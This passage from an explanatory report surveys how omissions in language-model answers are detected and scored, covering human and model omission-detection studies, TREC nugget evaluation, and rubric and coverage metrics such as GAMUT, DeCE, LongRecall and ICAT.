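Few of the questions people ask an assistant come with such a rule, and there is no formula for picking out the facts that matter to a saver. Chen and colleagues tried two tasks closer to this situation. In one, models wrote software tests from a description of what a program should do. Good tests accept every correct program and reject the wrong ones. The Qwen models could judge fairly well whether a given program was correct (F1 of 0.74 to 0.90), but the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Reasoning helped Opus, whose gap fell from 0.274 to 0.096, but did not help GPT-5.1. The models usually erred by computing the wrong expected output or inventing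 a requirement, rather than by forgetting a case, so this is evidence more about writing a standard of correctness than about omission. Chen and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Konstantinou and colleagues, in which models wrote individual test assertions better than they judged them. A single assertion doesn't have to be complete, so both findings could be right.

The other task was to list every English word that can express a given meaning, scored against WordNet, a large lexical database. The share of WordNet's words that the models listed rose from 23% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so the models' additional suggestions weren't necessarily mistakes. Nobody has tested whether reasoning helps with this task, although it resembles the saver's problem more than the other tasks do. Asking the same model repeatedly may not fix the omissions.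 In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues pooled ten attempts by the same model, and the pooled lists still contained at most 55% of the reference items.

### Reviewing someone else's list

Reviewing a nearly complete list should be easier than writing one from scratch. To test this, Chen and colleagues made three versions of each of 240 synonym lists: the original, one with two wrong words added, and one with two valid words removed. They asked models which words to remove and which to add.

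| Reviewer | Planted wrong words found | Planted omissions found | Unneeded additions per intact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found planted extras about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. For the largest model the ratio was only 2.3, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to each list that had nothing removed, so it may have found some of the missing words simply by suggesting many.

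GPT-5.1 looked better until Chen and colleagues subtracted its false alarms. On the word-and-rule lists, where it could see all 15 candidates, it found 94.3% of planted extras and 63.6% of planted omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the intact lists and additions to 54.4% of them. After the subtraction, it scored 0.30 for extras and 0.09 for omissions, and the omission score was not distinguishable from zero. On the synonym lists, its omission score was -0.27.

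That correction is severe because any word the model adds to an intact list counts as a false alarm, while a hit requires the exact word that the researchers removed. A reviewer who guessed at random would score well below zero on the synonyms. GPT-5.1 detected 56.9% of missing synonyms before the correction, so it clearly had some ability to find them. It found extra items more easily than missing ones on both kinds of list, with or without the correction, and this finding is more trustworthy than the corrected numbers.

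If reviewers find wrong items more easily than missing ones, several rounds of review may leave a list with fewer errors but no more complete than the first draft. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that had produced 43,227 school test items, where a review stage reduced the number of wrong answers in the answer keys but the number of missing ones rose. Among the fill-in-the-blank items that failed grading, the key lacked a valid answer in 316 cases and contained a wrong one in 33. The commercial grader that produced these counts repeated its failing verdicts on such items only 25% of the time, so the ratio is only suggestive.

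An incomplete list does more damage when it defines the correct answers in training. Chen and colleagues trained copies of a small model to supply a word with a given meaning. Some copies earned rewards for any word in the WordNet entry, and others for any word in an answer key written by another model, which contained about half of the valid words. Over six runs, the first group averaged 91.1% and the second 72.6%. Omissions caused only part of the difference, because the model-written keys also rewarded wrong words and the first group had the advantage of a reward that matched the final test. In a version with exact numerical rules, the model-written keys contained 93% of the right answers, and training on them lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

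### Weight, and knowing when to stop

A reader who can think of possible omissions still has to know how much each one matters. This difficulty doesn't show up in the word lists, because every word on them counts equally.

Specialists can often both identify what is missing and judge how much it matters. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer about how engineers tested a microphone array before using it. A domain expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test. The expert explained that most of the lessons for improving the array had come from this testing. Someone who had only heard of the test could have noticed the omission without knowing whether it was serious.

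The reader also needs some sense of when the list is finished. Chen and colleagues removed this decision by having models fill in a checkbox for each of the 15 words instead of writing a list, which fixed the output length and meant the models didn't have to copy words out. The 14-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.396 to 0.528, still far below its judging score of 0.761, so deciding when to stop was at most part of the difficulty. Stopping later did not help either. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training listed 8.5 words on average, when the correct lists averaged 4.9, and was no more accurate than the trained version.

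People can't rely on their own sense of having finished. Someone who runs out of ideas after four drawbacks may have found them all or may not know the rest, and the two feel much the same.

### Do people sense a gap they can't name?

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran the classic experiments on this question in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs covered a car that fails to start, with branches for faults such as a defective ignition or fuel system, and one for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some saw a tree with several branches removed.

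Anyone who noticed that branches were missing from the tree should have moved the cases from those branches to "all other problems". Suppose people with the full tree put 40 cases under three branches and 8 under "all other problems" (invented figures). If the researchers remove those three branches, "all other problems" should get all 48 cases. In the experiments, people moved far too few cases, and car mechanics also failed to adjust fully.

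This is more troubling than ignorance, because most drivers know that cars have ignition systems and would have recognised the branch if they had seen it. They didn't think of it when it was missing, so people also show the gap between judging and listing. The "all other problems" branch effectively prompted them to ask what else could go wrong, but that wasn't enough. Prompting a reader to ask "Is anything missing?" may therefore help less than one would hope. The experiments also showed that splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important, so people's sense of weight depends on the layout.

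In a more recent experiment, people could not have known the missing facts in advance. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 US participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side, so their article resembled the savings reply.

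People who read the one-sided articles rated their information as highly as the control group did, and felt just as competent to make a recommendation. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. People with less information were also slightly more confident, at 71 on a 100-point scale against 65 in the control group.

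The adequacy ratings are weaker evidence than the recommendations. Only one of the five questions behind them was about the amount of information. Others were about how relevant or trustworthy it was, and a one-sided article can be both. Participants also rated their curiosity about reading a second article at an average of 70 out of 100. They seem to have known in a general way that there was more to learn, without feeling that this should delay their decision.

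Half of those who had read a one-sided article then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would stick, but the data did not support this prediction. A majority kept their original recommendation (64% in one group and 68% in the other), but enough people switched that the two groups overall favoured merging about as often as the control group. Their confidence also fell. Many readers could evidently weigh the other side once they had read it, so they had lacked the arguments themselves.

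It is harder to observe how often people question what an AI answer leaves out. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A model checked each conversation for 11 user behaviours, including identifying missing context. Users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context in the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

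"Missing context" could mean a gap in Claude's answer or a gap in what the user told Claude, and Anthropic doesn't define it. Anthropic groups identifying missing context with checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning, as ways of evaluating output, and advises users to ask whether anything is missing from a polished result, which suggests a gap in the answer. But people who work with language models usually use "context" for the information a model has been given. A user who writes "I should have said that I need the money in six months" might well count as identifying missing context, although that has more to do with an unstated assumption than with an omission.

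Even if the phrase does refer to the answer, the 5.2 points may not show that finished-looking work makes people less critical. Anthropic suggests this as one possible explanation, but notes that factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, or that users may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. The index counts only what people type, so it would not count a user who notices a gap and fills it in without telling Claude.

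### Does expertise solve the problem?

Knowing the subject helps, but only partly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a follow-up to the fault-tree experiments, found that people with more domain knowledge were more accurate about what a cut-down tree had left out, but still didn't adjust fully for the omissions.

In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, three experts and their collaborators analysed 68 questions and answers about scientific papers and sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. Ten other scientists then questioned an AI system about papers they had written themselves and assessed its answers, so they had about as much relevant knowledge as a reader can have. They noticed mistakes and missing content without help, but going through the list of error patterns appeared to help them find things they had overlooked, mainly subtle fabrications and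 citation errors.

This fits the argument well, because someone who wrote a paper already knows what a summary of it should contain. These scientists also knew the answers to the questions they asked. Such conditions for checking completeness are unusual, because most people consult an assistant to learn something they don't know. We can't tell from the study how many omissions the scientists missed, since nobody had planted any and only the scientists were in a position to find them.

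The best evidence that omissions are no harder to notice than other errors comes from a study in which the researchers knew where the faults were. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro (who also worked on the scribe audits) and colleagues asked physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each saw 18 messages with drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In Fox and colleagues' own tests, however, LLM judges were much worse at catching omissions than false content.

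Expertise may explain part of this. A physician who answers patients every day has a rough list in mind of what a reply should include, and the patient's message narrows it. Such a reader doesn't have to consider everything a reply could say, so they may notice an omission about as easily as a wrong dose. The physicians were also preparing replies to send, which may have led them to think about what they would have written.

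But expertise should also have helped with the factual errors, and the physicians missed most of those. A simpler explanation is that many of them weren't reading very critically. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 95% that they were helpful. If a physician skims a draft and sends it, an omission and an error are equally likely to get through, so we can't tell from the similar rates which is harder to find. Some false statements in a medical reply also take medical knowledge to recognise, which would make errors harder to find and narrow the difference between the two.

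The study is too small to decide between these explanations. Each flawed draft got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to a digest by the medical reference service epocrates, so only five to seven caught each one. With only four flawed drafts, one glaring omission or one well-hidden error could have made the catch rates for omissions and errors similar. A better test would use many more drafts and include readers without medical training. If noticing omissions takes expertise, those readers should catch some of the plain factual errors and almost none of the omissions.

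Even taken at face value, the result is consistent with the logical argument, which is about being certain that nothing is missing. Only one of the 20 physicians dealt with all four flawed drafts. But the result does count against the stronger claim that omissions are always harder to catch than errors, at least for readers who already know what a reply should contain.

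## How is coverage scored against a written list of what belongs in the answer?

If someone else has written "mentions the exit penalty" on a list, a judge can check the savings reply for it, even if the judge would never have thought of it.

Most coverage scores rely on a written list of points that belong in the answer. People who know the subject write the list and decide how much each point matters. A human or LLM judge then checks whether the answer contains each point, and a formula combines these judgments into a score. The method still depends on the list's writers thinking of every point that matters.

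### Nuggets at TREC

The method goes back to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. In 2003, one track included "definition questions", which call for a collection of facts rather than a single name or date. Assessors broke a good answer down into "nuggets". *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original definition by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, which says that a nugget is a fact whose presence in a response an assessor can judge with a yes or no. Assessors then marked a nugget "vital" if a response had to contain it to be good, and "okay" if it was welcome but not necessary.

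TREC revived the method in 2024 for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Participants received 301 queries from Bing's search logs and could write up to 400 words on each. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" as its example. These are five of the query's nuggets, with a judge's verdicts on one answer.

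| Nugget | Importance | Does the answer contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Yes |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly |

The track's main measure is strict vital recall, the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains. The answer scores 2/4 here because a partial match earns nothing and the "okay" nugget doesn't count. A second measure weights all five nuggets equally, and the answer scores 2/5 on it.

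Writing a list by hand took about 2.5 hours per query, so the whole set would take around 750 hours. Pradeep and colleagues therefore automated both writing the lists and checking answers against them. In their AutoNuggetizer, GPT-4o reads the relevant documents, drafts up to 30 nuggets, labels their importance, keeps at most 20, and checks each answer for them. For comparison, NIST assessors wrote lists from scratch for 20 queries, edited machine-written drafts for another 36, and matched these nuggets to the answers by hand.

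The automatic scores ranked the 45 competing systems much as the assessors did. The researchers measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For vital recall, tau was 0.887 against the edited lists and 0.727 against the handwritten ones. Agreement was much weaker when the systems were ranked separately on each query, with averages between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the lists and the measure. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

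Much of the disagreement seems to come from the lists rather than the matching. When the researchers kept the lists that assessors had edited and automated only the matching, average agreement on individual queries rose from 0.490 to 0.662. This fits the earlier finding that models are better at judging a given item than at listing items themselves. It is hard to say how good 0.662 is, because the comparison used one assessor's verdicts and the researchers don't know how much two assessors would differ.

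In 2025, the track moved to longer requests with several parts. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give the example of a request about athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport, and the effects of equipment and training. Assessors group the nuggets by aspect, and an aspect counts as covered once the answer fully contains one of its nuggets. An answer with eight facts about pay and none about equipment might still have a respectable nugget score, but the aspect count would show that equipment was missing.

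### How GAMUT turns a structured rubric into yes/no checks

A flat list of nuggets can't express some common requirements. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names a few, but no particular dish has to be among them. If someone asks how to make a dish, the steps have to be in the right order. An LLM judge could assess these requirements on its own, but judges are more consistent when they answer simple yes-or-no questions.

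Chen and colleagues at Meta released the GAMUT benchmark with *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics* in August 2026. Its 1,813 questions are ones a person might ask while wearing smart glasses, such as what technique gives the pastry in front of them its layers. Rubric writers first describe a good answer in a structured form, and fixed rules then convert that structure into separate checks. Each part of a rubric belongs to one of five types.

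| Item type | Example | Checks it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | A specific date | One check |
| Strict list, where every item is required | The core ingredients of a dish | One check per item |
| Flexible list, where the answer needs enough items but no particular one | Dishes that use an ingredient | "At least N of the following", plus extra credit for naming more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One check per step, plus one or two on the order |
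| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One check for the related thing, plus one for each aspect of the connection |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", a pattern across its items that is checked separately. For example, if a dish can be made with any of several red meats, the meta-insight is that it nearly always contains some kind of red meat.

Each item also has one of three importance tiers. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical items, Valuable items improve it, and Context items are helpful background. Checks on the core requirement keep the item's tier, and checks on optional extras drop one tier. An Answer-Critical list of seven dishes therefore becomes one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven Valuable checks, one per dish. For longer lists, a few checks with higher thresholds replace the checks on individual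 entries.

Nearly all the questions need some of this structure. Only 2% of the rubrics consist entirely of isolated facts, and 86% include flexible lists. The average rubric converts into 15.2 checks.

An LLM judge gives each check one of four verdicts. If M checks are met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, then

tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose the savings question had five Answer-Critical checks: the higher rate, the guarantee, the lock-in, deposit insurance and its limit, and the exit penalty. The original reply meets the first three, partly meets the fourth because it mentions deposit insurance but not the limit, and misses the fifth. Its tier score is (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.70. If the reply had stated that leaving early is free, the fifth check would count as contradicted instead of missed, and the score would fall to (3 + 0.5 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.25.

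The final score is a weighted average of the three tiers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reply also scored 0.5 on Valuable checks and 0 on Context checks, its total would be 0.57 (0.42 + 0.15) with the penalty missing and 0.30 (0.15 + 0.15) with the false statement.

Because contradictions are penalized, leaving out an uncertain point can give a higher expected score than including it. In this example, a correct statement about the exit penalty would raise the tier score from 0.70 to 0.90, and a false one would lower it to 0.25. Including the statement therefore raises the expected score only if it is at least 69% likely to be correct. That threshold seems reasonable for a saver, who would be worse off believing that leaving is free than not knowing. But a false claim about something the rubric doesn't mention doesn't lower the score, so GAMUT can't replace a claim-level check.

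Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It met 55.2% of all checks, partly met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%, so the score is not the share of points it covered. Every other model also missed far more points than it contradicted. Part of the shortfall comes from not recognising the object in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7% when the researchers rewrote the questions to name the object.

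The contradiction penalty and the tiers both affect how the models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro met more checks than Claude Opus 4.8 (52.1% against 45.3%), but Opus scored slightly higher overall (53.1% against 51.8%) because it contradicted the rubric less than half as often and did better on the Answer-Critical tier.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge, and it drafted the rubrics. Its role as judge doesn't seem to have mattered, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking when it graded all the answers, with every score within 1.8 points. Its role in drafting may have mattered, because both judges used the same rubrics, which could favour the facts that Gemini models tend to mention. The drafts drew on web sources and people revised them, which should reduce any such bias. A better test would be to grade the same answers with rubrics first drafted by another company's model.

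### Starting from an expert's answer

Writing rubrics like GAMUT's takes a trained team, but an organisation may already have model answers written by its own experts. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation), a method developed for legal questions that derives its criteria from such a "gold" answer.

DeCE scores recall and precision separately. According to *Thomson* (2026), a later report by DeCE's developers, the recall criteria come only from the part of the gold answer that sets out what a response must contain. An LLM turns these requirements into checks and applies them to the model's answer. For precision, the LLM splits the model's answer into factual elements and verifies each one against the whole gold answer. Supporting detail in the gold answer can therefore confirm a claim even though responses aren't required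 to include it.

DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the judgements of four legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience. The correlation was 0.35 for an LLM that gave each answer a single rating and 0.12 for traditional measures of word overlap. The separate scores also showed that general-purpose models tended to do better on recall and specialised models on precision. A lawyer could use that to decide whether to check a model's answers mainly for gaps or for errors. The evidence comes from one legal task, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well in medicine or finance.

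### Matching points to text

Even with a perfect list, the judge has to recognise a point when the answer words it differently. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates this with a question about influential European film directors. The reference list names Federico Fellini, Jean-Luc Godard, Ingmar Bergman (listed as "Bergman") and Ryszard Boleslawski. The answer discusses Fellini under his nickname, Il Maestro, and spells Boleslawski's name "Richard Boleslavsky". It mentions Godard only as an influence on a later director, and the Bergman it discusses is Ingmar's son.

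The answer therefore covers Fellini and Boleslawski, for a recall of 2/4. A program that searches for the exact names would find Godard and Bergman instead. It would also report 2/4, so the score wouldn't reveal that it was wrong about all four directors.

LongRecall matches an answer against the reference points in three stages. It first splits the answer into facts that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names. For each reference point, it then picks a few facts that might match, starting with those that share wording with the point. An LLM then checks whether any of these facts, alone or together, establish the point. If none do, the program looks for facts with a similar meaning and checks again.

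The next table compares this method with simpler ones on three sets of questions. The scores are F1, which here measures how accurately each method identified the matches. Answers in QAMPARI and RoMQA are lists of names with supporting evidence, and those in ExpertQA are paragraphs on specialist subjects.

| Matching method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
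| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all points in one prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall with Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The second and third rows use the same model, so the gain comes from giving it a smaller task. With everything in one prompt, the model often matched a reference point to itself instead of to something in the answer. These models are now old, and a newer one might handle the single prompt better. A language model, Llama 3.3, also produced the labels treated as correct, but they agreed well with the three researchers' labels on samples of 80 pairs from QAMPARI and ExpertQA.

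The ExpertQA column is the most relevant to the savings reply, since most advice comes as prose. Even the best method reached only 0.55 there, partly because it is often unclear what should count as a match. One reference answer mentioned investment and job creation, while the model's answer discussed lost market access and economic uncertainty. Human graders accepted this as a match, but the LLMs rejected it. Most of the disagreements that Ardestani and colleagues analysed followed this pattern. Pradeep and colleagues likewise found GPT-4o somewhat stricter than NIST's assessors. Automatic scoring may therefore mark some points as missing that a human reader would consider present.

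### Does the score reward length?

A plain coverage formula has no penalty for extra sentences, so adding them never lowers an answer's score and may raise it. In GAMUT, an extra sentence loses points only if it contradicts the rubric. These scores are still better than F1@K in one respect, because they give no credit for facts that aren't on the list, such as the bank's founding year. Padding therefore helps only if it happens to include something on the list.

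Longer reports still tended to score higher on coverage in TREC's 2026 track, which allowed up to 1,024 words. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) entered seven systems and analysed the official scores in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*. Among reports on the same topic, the rank correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.42 with one set of human-written rubrics and 0.72 on other topics, which were scored with automatically generated nuggets.

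For 25 of the topics, the organisers scored every report against both a handwritten list and an automatic one. The table shows five of the seven systems, with word counts averaged over all 119 topics.

| Main model | Words per report | Vital coverage, handwritten list | Vital coverage, automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a planning stage | 937 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without one | 883 | 0.679 | 0.630 |
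| GLM-5 | 754 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 613 | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 389 | 0.460 | 0.139 |

The two long-winded systems scored nearly the same on both lists, while the other three scored 38% to 70% lower on the automatic one. Length may not be the cause, because the longest reports also came from the strongest model. But the same reports were scored against both lists, so the choice of list alone turned a moderate gap between GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into a very large one.

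Some reward for length is reasonable, since an answer usually needs more words to cover more points. On a question about rules for AI in hiring, the GLM-5 system wrote a 922-word draft, then mistakenly replaced it with a 21-word sentence. That sentence correctly received a coverage score of zero.

But readers don't always prefer the answer with more coverage. On 17 other topics, assessors compared whole reports side by side. The GLM-5 system did better than the wordier Sol system on 13 of them, although its vital coverage was lower (0.853 against 0.892). On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 report won 13 of its 14 comparisons despite covering only a quarter of the vital points, while the Sol report covered three quarters and won six of 14.

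The GLM-5 reports were shorter on 15 of the 17 topics and easier to read on all of them, but Zendel and colleagues found that neither difference predicted how strongly assessors preferred one report on a given topic. This is some evidence against the explanation that the assessors were tired of long reports. In a second batch, where assessors wrote their own nuggets before comparing reports, the Sol system came out ahead. Perhaps people value coverage more when they have just worked out what belongs in an answer. But the topics were also different, and the second result could be due to chance.

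Evaluators can limit the reward for length in several ways. TREC caps the number of words. Voorhees's original 2003 scoring allowed each response 100 characters for every nugget it contained, with a deduction for going over, but the RAG tracks' recall formulas dropped this length penalty. DeCE's precision score covers relevance as well as accuracy, so an evaluator who reads it alongside the recall score can see when a model is covering more points by adding material that doesn't belong. GAMUT's tiers help a little because all the Context checks together are worth only 0.1, so background alone can't earn much. Chen and colleagues don't report how scores vary with length, so it isn't clear whether this is enough.

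### Who decides the weights?

At TREC, the person or model that writes the list also decides which nuggets are vital. People marked about 60% of nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 66% to 70% of its own nuggets for the same queries. In 2026, the handwritten lists for two of the 25 topics had no vital nuggets. Any report would score zero on those topics, so the highest possible average was 0.92.

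The weighting can also change which system looks more complete. On the 17 topics with human-written rubrics, the GLM-5 system scored higher than one of the Sol systems on vital points (0.853 against 0.824) but lower when all points counted equally (0.821 against 0.862). With so few topics, these gaps may be noise.

In GAMUT, a model proposes the tier for each item and human reviewers can change it. Chen and colleagues chose the tier weights so that an answer covering all the Answer-Critical points and nothing else would earn roughly a passing score. These weights reflect their judgement of what a good answer looks like, whereas NOHARM's harm weights start from expert ratings of how much harm each omission could cause.

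The published scores for each tier give some idea of how much the weights affect the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first and Llama 3.2 11B comes last on all three tiers, so no choice of weights would change which model is first or last. Claude Opus 4.8 is third on Answer-Critical checks but fifth on Valuable ones, so someone who cared more about depth than about the essentials would rank it lower than GAMUT does.

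Each tier has a fixed share of the total score, so a check is worth less when its tier contains more checks. In an average rubric, an Answer-Critical check is worth about 0.10, a Valuable check 0.05 and a Context check 0.03. If a question has only two Answer-Critical checks, each is worth 0.30. Fixed shares prevent a long list of minor points from outweighing the essential ones, but they also mean that an equally serious omission can lower the score three times as much on one question as on another.

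No fixed weight can suit everyone who asks the question. The exit penalty matters much more to a saver who may need the money in six months than to one with plenty of cash elsewhere. A rubric's author has to choose weights for a typical saver, unless the question says more about the person asking.

### What happens to a good point that nobody listed?

A valid point that isn't on the list gets no credit at TREC, where the nuggets come from documents that the assessors or a model judged relevant. In 2025, assessors could add a new aspect if some nuggets didn't fit under the existing aspects. This improved the grouping but didn't add facts missing from the documents.

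DeCE may be harsher because it checks precision against the gold answer. A true and useful statement that the expert left out can count as unsupported, which could lower the model's score.

Chen and colleagues designed GAMUT's flexible lists partly to avoid this kind of unfairness. In their example with seven dishes, they say naming an eighth "neither helps nor hurts". That is true if the answer also names two of the seven, but an answer that names two equally good dishes that aren't on the list fails an Answer-Critical check. The judge is told to grade holistically and not mechanically, so it might pass such an answer anyway, but the check presents the seven dishes as the full set of acceptable answers.

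Thresholds still penalize good answers less than requiring every item on a list does. They work best when the list is long, because a good answer is then unlikely to miss nearly all of it. Half of GAMUT's flexible lists have four options or fewer, so an answer with valid but unlisted examples could easily miss the threshold.

The other remedy is to make the list more complete before using it. Yu and colleagues report that experts revised only 11.95% of DeCE's automatically written criteria, and present this as a sign that the method scales. The low revision rate is good evidence that most of the criteria belonged on the list, but weaker evidence that none were missing, because reviewers are generally better at spotting a wrong item than an absent one.

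GAMUT deals with omissions more directly. After drafting a rubric, the model flags any list or process that looks incomplete, then researches the question again from scratch instead of editing its draft. A small in-house team revises the result, because ordinary annotators could not improve on the model's version. The researchers stopped after one round of refinement because a second changed little. The rubrics may have been nearly complete by then, or the model may have been unable to find what was still missing.

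## How can completeness be estimated when nobody has the full list?

Most questions people ask an assistant have no rubric, and writing one takes hours of expert time. An evaluator can build a substitute list by asking a language model what a good answer should cover, or by extracting facts from documents on the subject. But the score won't reflect whether an answer covers a point missing from that list, and reviewers are poor at noticing such gaps.

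### Asking a model what an answer should cover

Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, presented ICAT, which adds a list of expected aspects to the usual claim-level check. An aspect is a broad topic that a good answer should address. Once ICAT has checked the answer's claims, it works out which aspects the supported ones address:

coverage = aspects addressed by at least one supported claim / all aspects

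The overall score combines coverage with claim precision, P, in a weighted harmonic mean:

ICAT score = (1 + β²) × P × coverage / (β² × P + coverage)

When β is 1 this is the ordinary F1, and a larger β gives coverage more weight. The method has three versions.

| Version | Source of the aspects | How ICAT matches claims to aspects |
|---|---|---|
| ICAT-M | People | Each claim takes the aspects that people assigned to the first document supporting it |
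| ICAT-S | People | An LLM matches them |
| ICAT-A | An LLM, which lists up to ten | An LLM matches them |

Only ICAT-A works when nobody has written a list. For the savings question, the LLM might list returns, safety, access to the money and the effect of changing interest rates. The original reply addresses three of the four, so its coverage is 0.75 and its ICAT score is 0.86. Leaving out the exit penalty does not lower its score, because the claim about the lock-in already covers "access to the money". Broad aspects are easier to list completely than specific facts, but an answer can address all of them and still leave out something serious.

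To test ICAT, Samarinas and colleagues took 50 queries from TREC's Web Track, for which people had already listed up to seven aspects each. Four LLMs answered the queries, and three crowdworkers marked which aspects each answer covered. The next table shows the correlation between ICAT's coverage scores and the crowdworkers' when Llama 3.1 70B matches claims to aspects.

| Version | Evidence from a fixed document collection | Evidence from web search |
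|---|---|---|
| ICAT-M | 0.20 | not tested |
| ICAT-S | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ICAT-A | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The paper's abstract claims a "strong correlation with human judgments", which somewhat overstates the result for ICAT-S and doesn't fit ICAT-A. Samarinas and colleagues defend ICAT-A by saying that its aspects looked more exhaustive than TREC's. They may well be right. The crowdworkers scored answers against TREC's list while ICAT-A used its own, so the two could disagree without either being wrong. TREC's list also had a different purpose. According to *CoverageBench* (2026), the Web Track focused on the possible meanings of a short query, whereas a detailed question needs several aspects of a single meaning.

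However, Samarinas and colleagues didn't measure whether the automatic lists were more complete. Their annotators judged about 96% of the generated aspects relevant, but that figure doesn't measure how many aspects were missing. The paper also warns that if similar models write both the aspects and the answer, they may omit the same topics, which would make the answer look more complete than it is.

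The score also depends on the evidence used to check the answer. GPT-4's answers had a precision of 0.34 when ICAT checked them against a collection of web pages from 2009, and 0.75 when it used web search. ICAT doesn't count unsupported claims towards an aspect, so poor evidence can also make a topic look absent even though the answer discusses it. GPT-4's coverage under ICAT-A rose from 0.46 to 0.54 with web search.

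### Taking the list from documents

Dejl and colleagues avoid asking a model what belongs in an answer. Their metrics take the question, the answer and a set of background texts, and assume that the texts together contain all the key information. Each metric sorts the relevant facts in those texts into covered and missing:

comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

This produces a list of what the answer left out, which recall at K does not. The three metrics differ in how they find the missing facts.

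The entailment-based metric has an LLM split the answer and the source texts into single statements, rate each source statement's relevance from 1 to 5, and drop those below 3.5. The LLM then looks at pairs of statements and decides whether one entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. A source statement is covered if something in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements. Statements that entail each other count as one fact. The method can also find the smallest set of statements that would complete the answer, but it takes a lot of computation. Checking an answer with 10 statements against source texts with 50 requires 3,450 comparisons.

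In the question-based metric, the LLM writes questions that the texts and the reply address, such as "Is there a charge for leaving early?" It answers each question using only the reply, and also using each text on its own. If the bank's terms answer a question and the reply doesn't, the reply is missing that fact. This method needs fewer comparisons, because only answers to the same question are compared, and the LLM can read each fact in context.

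Direct prompting is the simplest approach. An LLM gets the question, the texts and the reply, and lists the covered and missing facts in one go.

The main test used 1,200 answers to questions on which two Wikipedia passages disagree. For example, one passage states that Microsoft Office 2013 runs on Windows Server 2022 and another that it doesn't, so an answer of "yes" covers only half the evidence. People had labelled whether each answer used both passages, one or neither. A metric matched the label if it scored the answer 1 for both, between 0 and 1 for one, or 0 for neither. A second test used 500 artificial conflicts. Averaged over both tests, direct prompting with its best LLM matched the labels 85% of the time, and the question-based metric 81%.

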